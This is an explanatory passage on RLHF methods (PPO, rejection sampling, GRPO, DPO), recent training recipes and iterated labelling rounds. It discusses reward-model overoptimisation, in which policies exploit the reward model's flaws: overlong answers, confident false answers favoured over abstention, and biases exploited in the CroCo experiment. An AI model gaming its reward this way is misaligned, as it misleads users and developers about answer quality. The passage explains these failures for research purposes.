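| Correct | 0.3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

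With η = 1, the three products are 0.5 × e = 1.36, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 3.78, gives the fourth column. Halving η doubles every exponent, so the probabilities move further from their starting values.

Training makes the correct answer much more likely, as intended, but abstention nearly disappears because the reward model gave it the lowest score. When the policy doesn't answer correctly, it is therefore more likely than before to give the partly false answer instead of abstaining. The reference model was 2.5 times as likely to give the partly false answer as to abstain. After training, the policy is about 7 times as likely to do so with η = 1, and 18 times with η = 0.5.

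If the partly false answer scored 0 and the abstention scored 1, the policy would instead end up at 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17 with η = 1, so most of the abstentions would remain. Because the loop has no information about the truth except the scores, the false answer would rise to 0.78 if the reward model mistakenly swapped the scores of the false and the correct answers.

Training also cannot add knowledge that the reference model lacks. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0, no reward can raise it, and training will shift probability from the abstention to the false answer.

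Only r/η appears in the solution, so η means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving η. This is one reason Meta rescaled its scores.

### How scores become updates

Nobody can compute the ideal solution directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The developers also can't pass the reward back through the policy as they would an ordinary training error, because the policy chooses whole tokens at random and its choices don't vary smoothly. Policy-gradient methods get round this by estimating the best direction from samples:

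$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and the gradient of log π is the direction in which to change them to make answer y more probable. The advantage, A, is the answer's penalised reward minus a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average score. The update makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

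In the example, the penalty starts at 0 and the policy's average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1. The advantages are therefore −0.1 for the partly false answer, 0.9 for the correct one and −1.1 for "I don't know". As the correct answer becomes more common, its penalty grows, and the other two begin to receive bonuses. With η = 1, the policy stops changing when the probabilities reach 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, because all three penalised rewards then equal 1.33 and every advantage is 0.

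The baseline makes each update much less noisy without changing the update's direction on average. Suppose the reward model added 10 to every score. Without a baseline, any answer the policy sampled would become more probable, even the worst one, and the differences between answers would show only after a great many samples. The main methods differ largely in how they estimate this baseline.

In theory, every answer should come from the current policy. Lambert explains that this would slow training down substantially, so many systems generate answers on some machines while they train on others. The answers then come from a slightly outdated policy, so most "on-policy" training of language models is only approximately on-policy.

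### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard method in early RLHF, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. It makes several updates from one batch of answers while limiting how far those updates can go. For each token y_k, it compares the probability under the policy being updated with the probability under the policy that wrote the batch:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})}$$

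It then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big)$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled, a positive advantage raises that probability until it passes 0.12, and a negative advantage lowers it until it falls below 0.08. After that, the token contributes nothing to the update. If the probability has moved in the opposite direction from the one the advantage favors, the token still contributes, however far the probability has moved.

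Clipping limits how much the policy changes in a single step by comparing it with the version that generated the current batch. These changes can still accumulate, and ten steps that each raised a token's probability by 20% would multiply it by about six. The KL penalty limits the total change over the run by comparing the policy with the fixed reference model.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a further language model that predicts, at each token, the reward the finished answer will earn. This allows different tokens in one answer to have different advantages. If an answer begins well and then cites a paper that doesn't exist, a good value model's prediction will drop at the citation, and those tokens will get the blame. But the value model learns from the reward model's scores, so it can notice only the faults that affect them. (Some methods against hallucination give rewards to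 individual tokens or claims.)

The value model also adds to the memory PPO needs. Dong and colleagues count four models: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. If each has 70 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, they take up 560 gigabytes, not counting the other data held in memory during training. Developers can save memory by using a smaller reward model, as OpenAI did when it used one with 6 billion parameters for its 175-billion-parameter policy. PPO is also hard to tune. Dong and colleagues chose a different method for their project partly because they lacked the resources to search for good settings on a large model.

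Meta published its PPO settings for Llama 2:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers per iteration | 512 |
| Answers per update | 64 |
| Clipping range, ε | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient, 7B and 13B models | 0.01 |
| KL coefficient, 34B and 70B models | 0.005 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| Iterations | 200 to 400 |
| Time per iteration, 70B model | about 330 seconds |

Each iteration therefore made eight updates, and a full run used about 100,000 to 200,000 answers. A full run took 18 to 37 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating the answers was about 20 times slower until Meta began gathering the model's weights together on each machine beforehand.

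These coefficients are much smaller than those in the three-answer example. Meta's scores had a standard deviation of 1, so with η = 0.01, if two answers scored one standard deviation apart, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of the better one over the worse one by e^100, a number with 44 digits. No run of 400 iterations gets anywhere near that, so the ideal solution shows only the direction in which training pushes the policy. How far the policy moved must have depended heavily on the learning rate and on when Meta stopped training, which it decided by testing on held-out prompts.

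PPO can also damage abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. InstructGPT got worse on some public language benchmarks, so OpenAI mixed next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates.

### Rejection sampling

In a simpler method, the policy generates K answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers as if people had written them. This method needs no value model, clipping or advantages. Xiong and colleagues describe it as a stable baseline with few settings to tune.

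With K = 4 in the three-answer example, rejection sampling selects the correct answer whenever it appears at least once, which happens 76% of the time. It selects the partly false answer 24% of the time, and "I don't know" only when all four samples abstain, which happens 0.16% of the time. One round can therefore remove abstention more thoroughly than the ideal solution with η = 0.5, even though it moves less probability to the correct answer. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so an abstention that scores just below another sampled answer is never selected.

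Rejection sampling usually has no explicit KL penalty, but K limits how far the selected answers can be from the policy's normal answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, a bound that Dong and colleagues also cite. It is 0.64 for K = 4 and 1.20 for K = 8. This limit applies to one round, and more rounds can take the policy further.

Meta used only rejection sampling in the early rounds of RLHF on Llama 2, and later added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampled model. It generated the samples with only its 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. One version, trained only on samples from the version before it, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best samples from all earlier rounds, which it said fixed such problems.

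The method discards the losing answers, so it doesn't train directly against them. If three of four answers to a dangerous request are harmful in different ways, the policy learns to imitate the fourth but gets no separate signal about what was wrong with the others.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics, keeps PPO's clipping and drops the value model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a value model is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. In its place, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dynamic baseline, because it changes along with the policy. For answer i,

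$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy from the three-answer example writes a partly false answer, the correct one, "I don't know" and the partly false answer again. The rewards are 1, 2, 0 and 1. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. The update makes the correct answer more probable and the abstention less so. The false answer is average for its group and gets no push of its own.

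Standard GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of the reward. It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026) lists this as a limitation, because a single score for a whole answer makes it very hard to tell which tokens contributed to it. If a five-paragraph answer contains one invented date, the tokens in that date get the same advantage as all the others.

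If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This often happens when a program marks answers right or wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely*, a 2025 paper on GRPO, therefore updated the policy only after collecting enough answers with non-zero advantages.

A reward model rarely gives identical scores, but GRPO can exaggerate small differences between them. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 0 and 1. Meta's reward models did little better than chance on pairs of nearly equal quality, so when scores are this close, GRPO can make full-sized updates from what is mostly noise.

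A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages for the rewards 1, 2, 0 and 1 are a hundred times as large as those for the nearly equal scores. Lambert notes that the division can help when only one answer in a group gets a hard question right, because dividing by the small standard deviation strengthens a useful signal. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is similar but compares each answer with the average of the others. For the rewards 1, 2, 0 and 1 it gives 0, 1.33, −1.33 and 0, which is Dr. GRPO's result multiplied by a constant.

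Answer length also affects the update, because the usual GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers. If "I don't know" takes 5 tokens and a wrong explanation takes 100, each token of the abstention has 20 times the weight. If both answers score equally badly, the policy will tend to unlearn the abstention faster. Some developers instead give all tokens in a batch the same weight, which removes this difference but lets long answers dominate the update.

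Very large models have prompted further changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the token ratios that PPO and GRPO clip can fluctuate sharply. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) instead uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 100-token answer becomes five times as probable and the others don't change, that ratio is only 1.02. Another method, CISPO, caps the ratio's influence but lets every token keep contributing to the update, so rare but important tokens aren't left out.

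GRPO suits tasks where sampling many answers to one prompt is easy and memory is limited. It is also used outside mathematics. For example, DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3 on human preferences.

### DPO

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the ideal solution above. Solving that equation for the reward gives

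$$r(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \eta \log Z(x)$$

The sum Z(x) is what makes the ideal solution impossible to compute. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\eta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

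where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Say a labeller chose the correct answer over the partly false one, and η = 1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. When the probabilities reach 0.59 and 0.36, the logarithms are 0.67 and −0.33. The gap is 1, the same as the gap between the two rewards, and the loss is 0.31.

Training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, giving more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue.

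The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Suppose the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.3 to 0.2 and that of the partly false one from 0.5 to 0.1. The gap is now 1.2 and the loss has fallen to 0.26. The remaining 0.7 of the probability is now on answers outside the pair. In this example the only such answer is "I don't know", but a real model can give countless others that nobody has compared.

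Basic, offline DPO works best when the preference pairs came from the reference model. When they came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the chosen answers to get a reference closer to that model. In theory, DPO and the two-stage method have the same ideal solution, but Xiong and colleagues argue that DPO would need unlimited data covering every prompt and answer to be sure of reaching it.

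DPO becomes online when the current policy generates the answers for new preference pairs. Dong and colleagues did this in three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the policy generated several answers per prompt at two temperatures, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. The researchers then ran DPO on all pairs collected so far, with η = 0.1 and the original supervised model as the reference. Starting each round from the previous round's policy instead of afresh halved the training time without visible loss of quality. Online DPO again needs a reward model or another judge, but it still avoids the value model and most of PPO's tuning.

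Developers with little computing power and a good set of existing comparisons tend to choose offline DPO. Those who can generate and score answers throughout training have more options, and Lambert writes that many of the policy-gradient methods can be tuned to fit a given task. He considers the data more important than the algorithm.

### What developers reported using in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed training recipes come from developers who release their models' weights. Most published recipes combine several methods, and only some of the stages use comparisons by people or AI judges. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published full details of how they train ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders can't tell which update method those models use.

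Tülu 3, from late 2024, followed supervised fine-tuning with preference training on about a million pairs, including answers from the model itself. The last step was reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, gave reinforcement learning a much larger role. According to Lambert, DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 reasoning examples, then used GRPO to train it at length on problems with checkable answers. Near the end of that stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned on those. It used reward models for general preferences only in the last stage, alongside more checkable problems. Alibaba trained its larger Qwen 3 models in a similar way.

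The KL penalty became less common as checkable rewards spread, and many recipes for reasoning models turn it off. With η at 0, the ideal policy in the three-answer example always gives the top-scoring answer, which is the correct one. This is a good result if a program has verified the answer, but if a reward model mistakenly scores a wrong answer highest, the policy gives that wrong answer every time. In either case, it never abstains unless abstention earns the top score.

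Several newer recipes end with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developers fine-tune a separate expert model for each of several skills and train it with reinforcement learning. The final policy then writes answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those the experts would have given. This keeps the sampling step of the loop but replaces the single score with guidance on every token. Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to document the method in its current form. Kimi K3 used nine experts, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

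Lambert cautions that developers are far from unanimous about distillation and that recipes have become more varied. When developers do use it, human preferences may reach the final policy only through the expert models. If labellers' comparisons trained one of those experts to present guesses as fact, the final policy can learn the same behaviour from it, even if no reward model scores the final policy's own answers.

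## Further rounds with fresh feedback

The reward model's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy towards answers unlike any that people have compared. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but the answers no longer improve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention policies in InstructGPT-style experiments that wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

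The reward alone gives no sign that this has happened. The main remedy is a fresh-label round, with people comparing the new policy's answers.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking true quality throughout a training run takes many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised against the small models and scored the results with the gold one.

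The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Quality rises faster when α is larger, and it peaks earlier and lower when β is larger. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. By d = 12.2, quality has fallen back to its starting level.

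Picking the best of n answers with the reward model, without training the policy, gave a slightly different curve, d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Larger policies started out better and gained less than smaller ones, and their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

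Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't improve answers at any given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds elsewhere, the penalty can keep a policy from training past the peak in answer quality but can't make that peak higher.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of comparison data to the formula. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, their version explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting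 for answer length didn't prevent the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

To test for overoptimisation, Bai and colleagues split their human-labelled comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation than smaller ones.

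This check needs no new labels, but it can't detect faults that both reward models share. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves, so if they rewarded dead links, both models probably did too, and their scores would rise together.

### What extra rounds could add

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. Suppose developers divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new labels for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

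$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the same made-up values of α and β:

| Distance d | KL divergence if covered in one round | Gold score after one round | Gold score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

Fresh labels add little while the policy is close to its starting point, but a great deal once it has moved beyond the point where a single round works best. The gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one to two adds as much as going from four to eight.

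These figures are probably too optimistic. Gao and colleagues didn't run several rounds, and they expected the formula to fail for very short rounds.

The formula also shows which errors fresh labels can fix. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to reward models failing on unfamiliar answers, which comparisons of those answers address directly. But reward models also make random errors, and training a policy for high scores favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. In the formula, extra rounds don't reduce this effect. Extra rounds also don't help when the labels are wrong. The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, but real labellers can prefer a confident false answer in every round.

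### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues collected fresh comparisons because their reward models were least reliable on high-scoring answers. They suspected that the data contained too few such answers, and the easiest way to get more was to generate them with the best available policies.

The project gathered three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The base set had 44,000, all between answers from a model without RLHF. Another 52,000 came from rejection sampling. The last 22,000 came from RLHF policies that the team updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. (This online set contained no red-teaming data.)

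RLHF tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, so the team worried that the new data would all look alike. It therefore gave crowdworkers access to several policies at once, from different points in training and different weeks. This also let the team compare versions directly.

The final reward model, trained on all three sets, predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampled data and 67% on the online data. Bai and colleagues were encouraged by the decline, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. However, the online set was also the smallest, which may account for part of the drop.

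Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained only on the first two sets. But the comparison was unfair, because the online policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. So the researchers ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. They then used each reward model to train a policy, keeping all other settings identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

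This is still some of the best evidence for fresh human labels, since people both supplied the comparisons and judged the results. It shows that comparisons of newer, better answers can help more than extra comparisons of old ones, but not how much the weekly rounds contributed, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The crowdworkers also changed during the project and probably got better at the task, which may also have improved the later labels.

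The weekly rounds also didn't make the reward model's scores trustworthy. If a policy's average score rises by 1, people should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The online policies improved during training, but crowdworkers' preferences didn't match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's answers.

### The five versions of Llama 2

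Meta worked on a much larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five RLHF versions of the chat model, V1 to V5. Before each new version, it gathered comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike its training data.

V3, which was trained only on V2's samples, got worse at rhyming even though overall quality kept improving. This could happen if few of V2's highest-scoring samples rhymed, because V3 would then have few rhyming examples to train on and would produce even fewer rhymes itself.

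Meta noticed the problem by reading outputs. To fix this, it reused the best samples from all earlier versions, but it gave no figures for the fix. Developers could easily miss a similar loss in a skill they don't think to check.

Meta mostly used its newest reward models to choose between candidate models, and confirmed major versions with human ratings. It also used a more general reward model, trained on varied public comparisons, to watch for overoptimisation. The two sets of scores had not diverged, which Meta suspected was partly due to its repeated rounds.

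Even so, the results depended on the judge. Llama 2 passed ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3 according to Meta's own reward models, which it had been trained against. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters put the largest model roughly level with ChatGPT on helpfulness, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties, but they used a different set of about 4,000 prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

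Llama 2's development included no controlled experiment like Anthropic's. Between V1 and V5, Meta also gathered more data, improved its reward models and added PPO, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from labelling the newest model's answers.

### What to keep between rounds

At the start of each round, developers have to decide what to do with the old comparisons, reward models and policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. They repeated most experiments eight times with different random seeds.

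Multiple rounds beat a single round with every approach to handling the data. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at even higher divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every approach.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the newest batch or sampling from all batches to keep the total constant. The advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. However, this method makes the training set grow with every round.

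Instead of keeping all the data, Wolf and colleagues tried combining all the reward models so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With small reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did only about as well as using the newest model alone. With larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did almost as well as keeping all the data.

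The policy's starting point mattered most when a round had gone wrong. Restarting each round from the supervised model was safest. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy never recovered from early overoptimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover, and the results didn't catch up with those from restarting.

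These results conflict with those of Dong and colleagues, who found that continuing from the previous policy halved the training time without visible loss. The difference may come from how much each team optimized its policy. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, which gave the policy ample time to pass its peak. Continuing may be fine if every round stops early enough, but developers won't always know whether it did. Restarting also prevents distance from accumulating across rounds, as Gao and colleagues assumed it would in their estimate for k rounds, so the gains in their formula may be hard to get safely.

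If developers keep every comparison and retrain the reward model from scratch each round, the computation needed grows with every round. With 20,000 new comparisons per round, ten rounds of retraining process 1.1 million comparisons, of which only 200,000 are distinct. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes a method that uses each comparison once and then discards it.

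*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that work, explains the mechanism. The reward model uses a language model, without its last layer, to turn each answer into a fixed list of numbers, called features. Training adjusts only the weights that turn those features into a score. For each new comparison, the method calculates which way to move the weights. It also keeps a running matrix that records how much earlier comparisons revealed about each direction, so the weights move little in well-tested directions and further in new ones. The matrix replaces the old data, so storage and the time per update stay constant.

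The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with public comparisons. Their guarantees assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, which is a strong assumption when the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers. If the features don't separate a real citation from an invented one, the reward model can't distinguish them however its weights are adjusted.

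### Can new answers replace new labels?

Human labels are slow to collect, so many projects keep the reward model fixed and use it to score new answers. It isn't obvious that this should help, because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it was trained on, and offline DPO can learn from those comparisons directly. Without fresh human labels to add information, new answers can only help by making better use of the information in the existing comparisons.

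*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using IPO, a loss similar to DPO's. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy learned from a fixed set of answer pairs. In the online runs, a preference model trained on the same pairs judged the current policy's answers. An 11-billion-parameter model, rather than people, supplied the original labels and judged the results.

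At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better answers than offline training, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for chatbot conversations and harmlessness. Both methods eventually overoptimised.

The researchers then tested possible explanations, including that online training covers more varied answers. They saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them, which barely helped except on the chatbot data. Training on the same data in its original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the benefit came largely from getting each answer at the right time, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

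Better answers in the training data didn't explain the gap between online and offline training either. When Tang and colleagues trained a policy offline on pairs from a finished online policy, it was only slightly better than the supervised model it started from. Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

The offline policies did improve at the task their loss trains, telling the winning answer from the losing one in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs. The online policies stayed at about 50% or below but still wrote better answers. The offline policies also made the winning answers less likely, which losses like DPO's allow. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows a similar split between accuracy and answer quality on Anthropic's comparisons. As offline DPO continued, accuracy on unseen pairs kept improving while the policy's win rate peaked and then fell.

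In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often it generated new answers. The same fixed reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests in every run. AI judges then compared the results on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks. For mathematics, a program checked the answers in both training and testing.

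| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard score, GPT-4o judge | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| DPO, new answers from an updated policy every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9% |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8 | – |
| DPO, every step | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
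| GRPO, every step | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

Offline DPO scored lowest of the trained models on all three tests. On AlpacaEval and Math500, its gap to the next method was larger than the differences among the others. On Arena-Hard, the others varied more widely, from 43.0 to 54.3. Updating the answer-generating policy every ten steps captured most of the benefit on AlpacaEval but less of it on Arena-Hard. For mathematics, updating every hundred steps was enough. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little delay does no harm. Delayed updates also make training more efficient, because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

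Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer a reasonable defence of offline training. They accept that DPO usually does better with repeated rounds of new answers, as Dong and colleagues and others had found, but argue that part of the advantage comes from having a separate reward model. In their experiments with policies of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, a separate reward model learned preferences more accurately than a DPO policy trained on the same comparisons.

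Their alternative, DP3O, first trains a separate preference model, then trains the policy offline on both that model's probabilities and the original labels. A pair with a predicted 60–40 preference therefore has less influence than one with a clear winner. DP3O beat other offline methods and performed about as well as DPO with repeated rounds, in about 42% less training time.

This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues, who also found separate preference models more accurate but found no evidence that a policy with better accuracy on pairs wrote better answers. Both results could hold if the benefit comes from the probabilities, which determine how much each comparison counts in training the policy, but neither experiment establishes whether it does.

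Existing data can also be more useful at some stages of training than at others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that DPO needs different kinds of answers as training progresses, and notes that some projects start with other models' answers before moving to the policy's own. Tang and colleagues found that fixed pairs worked better when at least one of the answers came from the starting policy. They don't think offline methods are bound to do worse, since an offline method is effectively online if developers keep refreshing its dataset. *Explicit Preference Optimization* also accepts that online training often works better, but argues that offline methods beyond DPO are still worth developing. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that many "online" DPO methods are only partly online because they collect answers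 in batches.

For general answer quality, the evidence favours training on recent answers from the policy. Well-chosen fixed data with a good preference model can come close, which matters to teams that can't generate answers throughout training. The advantage of recent answers also depends on the reward model. In the *CroCo* experiment, online training barely helped because the policy exploited the reward model's biases, and generating new answers more often would probably have made that worse.

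None of these studies measures the value of fresh human labels. Tang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues all used models as judges, and they didn't train their reward models on new human comparisons between rounds. The strongest experiments with fresh human labels are still the older ones.

### Choices for a team running its own rounds

Answers and labels can be refreshed on different schedules. New answers need only computing time, so a team can generate them every few updates. For labels, Anthropic and Meta both worked in roughly weekly cycles, but how far the policy has moved is a better guide to when new ones are needed. A team can have people compare a small sample of the current policy's answers and check how often the reward model's preferences match theirs. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to detect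 a fall from 74% to 67%. After a drop that large, a new round is probably more useful than further training. Part of the drop may occur only because the answers have become closer in quality, so the team should also check whether people still prefer the newest policy to an older one.

If the last policy in a run is already overoptimised, most of its answers may share one fault, such as being too long. Labellers comparing two overlong answers can't express a preference for a short one. Including answers from earlier versions gives them that option and helps the team find when quality peaked. Bai and colleagues called human comparisons between saved versions the rigorous way to test a reward model, though they found it slow and expensive. Meta did something similar by drawing answers from both its new model and the previous one in the next labelling batch.

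Sampling settings also need rechecking between rounds, because RLHF makes a policy's answers more alike. Meta found that the best temperature changed during training, so a setting that gave enough variety in one round could give too little in the next. For an RLHF version of Llama 2, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples per prompt. New prompts help as well. Bai and colleagues added 369,000 prompts written by a language model to 137,000 from their existing data, and found that policies learned about equally efficiently from both kinds.

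A cautious team would keep its old comparisons, restart the policy from the supervised model, and save good samples from every version. It would also keep testing skills that the new labels don't cover. Restarting takes more computing time, but it prevents one bad round from harming all the later ones.

### How much human labelling developers still use

Anthropic's 22,000 online comparisons and Meta's total of 1.4 million date from 2022 and 2023 and are a poor guide to present practice. AI judges and automatic checks have since taken over much of the work of judging responses. Some recent training recipes, such as DeepSeek-R1's, include a reward model for general preferences, but that doesn't show whether people or another model supplied the comparisons.

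Lambert reported in 2025 that leading developers treat human comparison data as a competitive advantage, which is the clearest sign that they still want it. This also gives them a reason to keep the details private, so outsiders can't work out how many comparisons people make for each new model at OpenAI or Anthropic, or how often people judge the newest policy's answers. Outsiders also can't tell whether ChatGPT or Claude still goes through weekly human rounds like those of 2022, though the spread of AI judges doesn't mean that people no longer take part.

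## Using the loop against harmful responses

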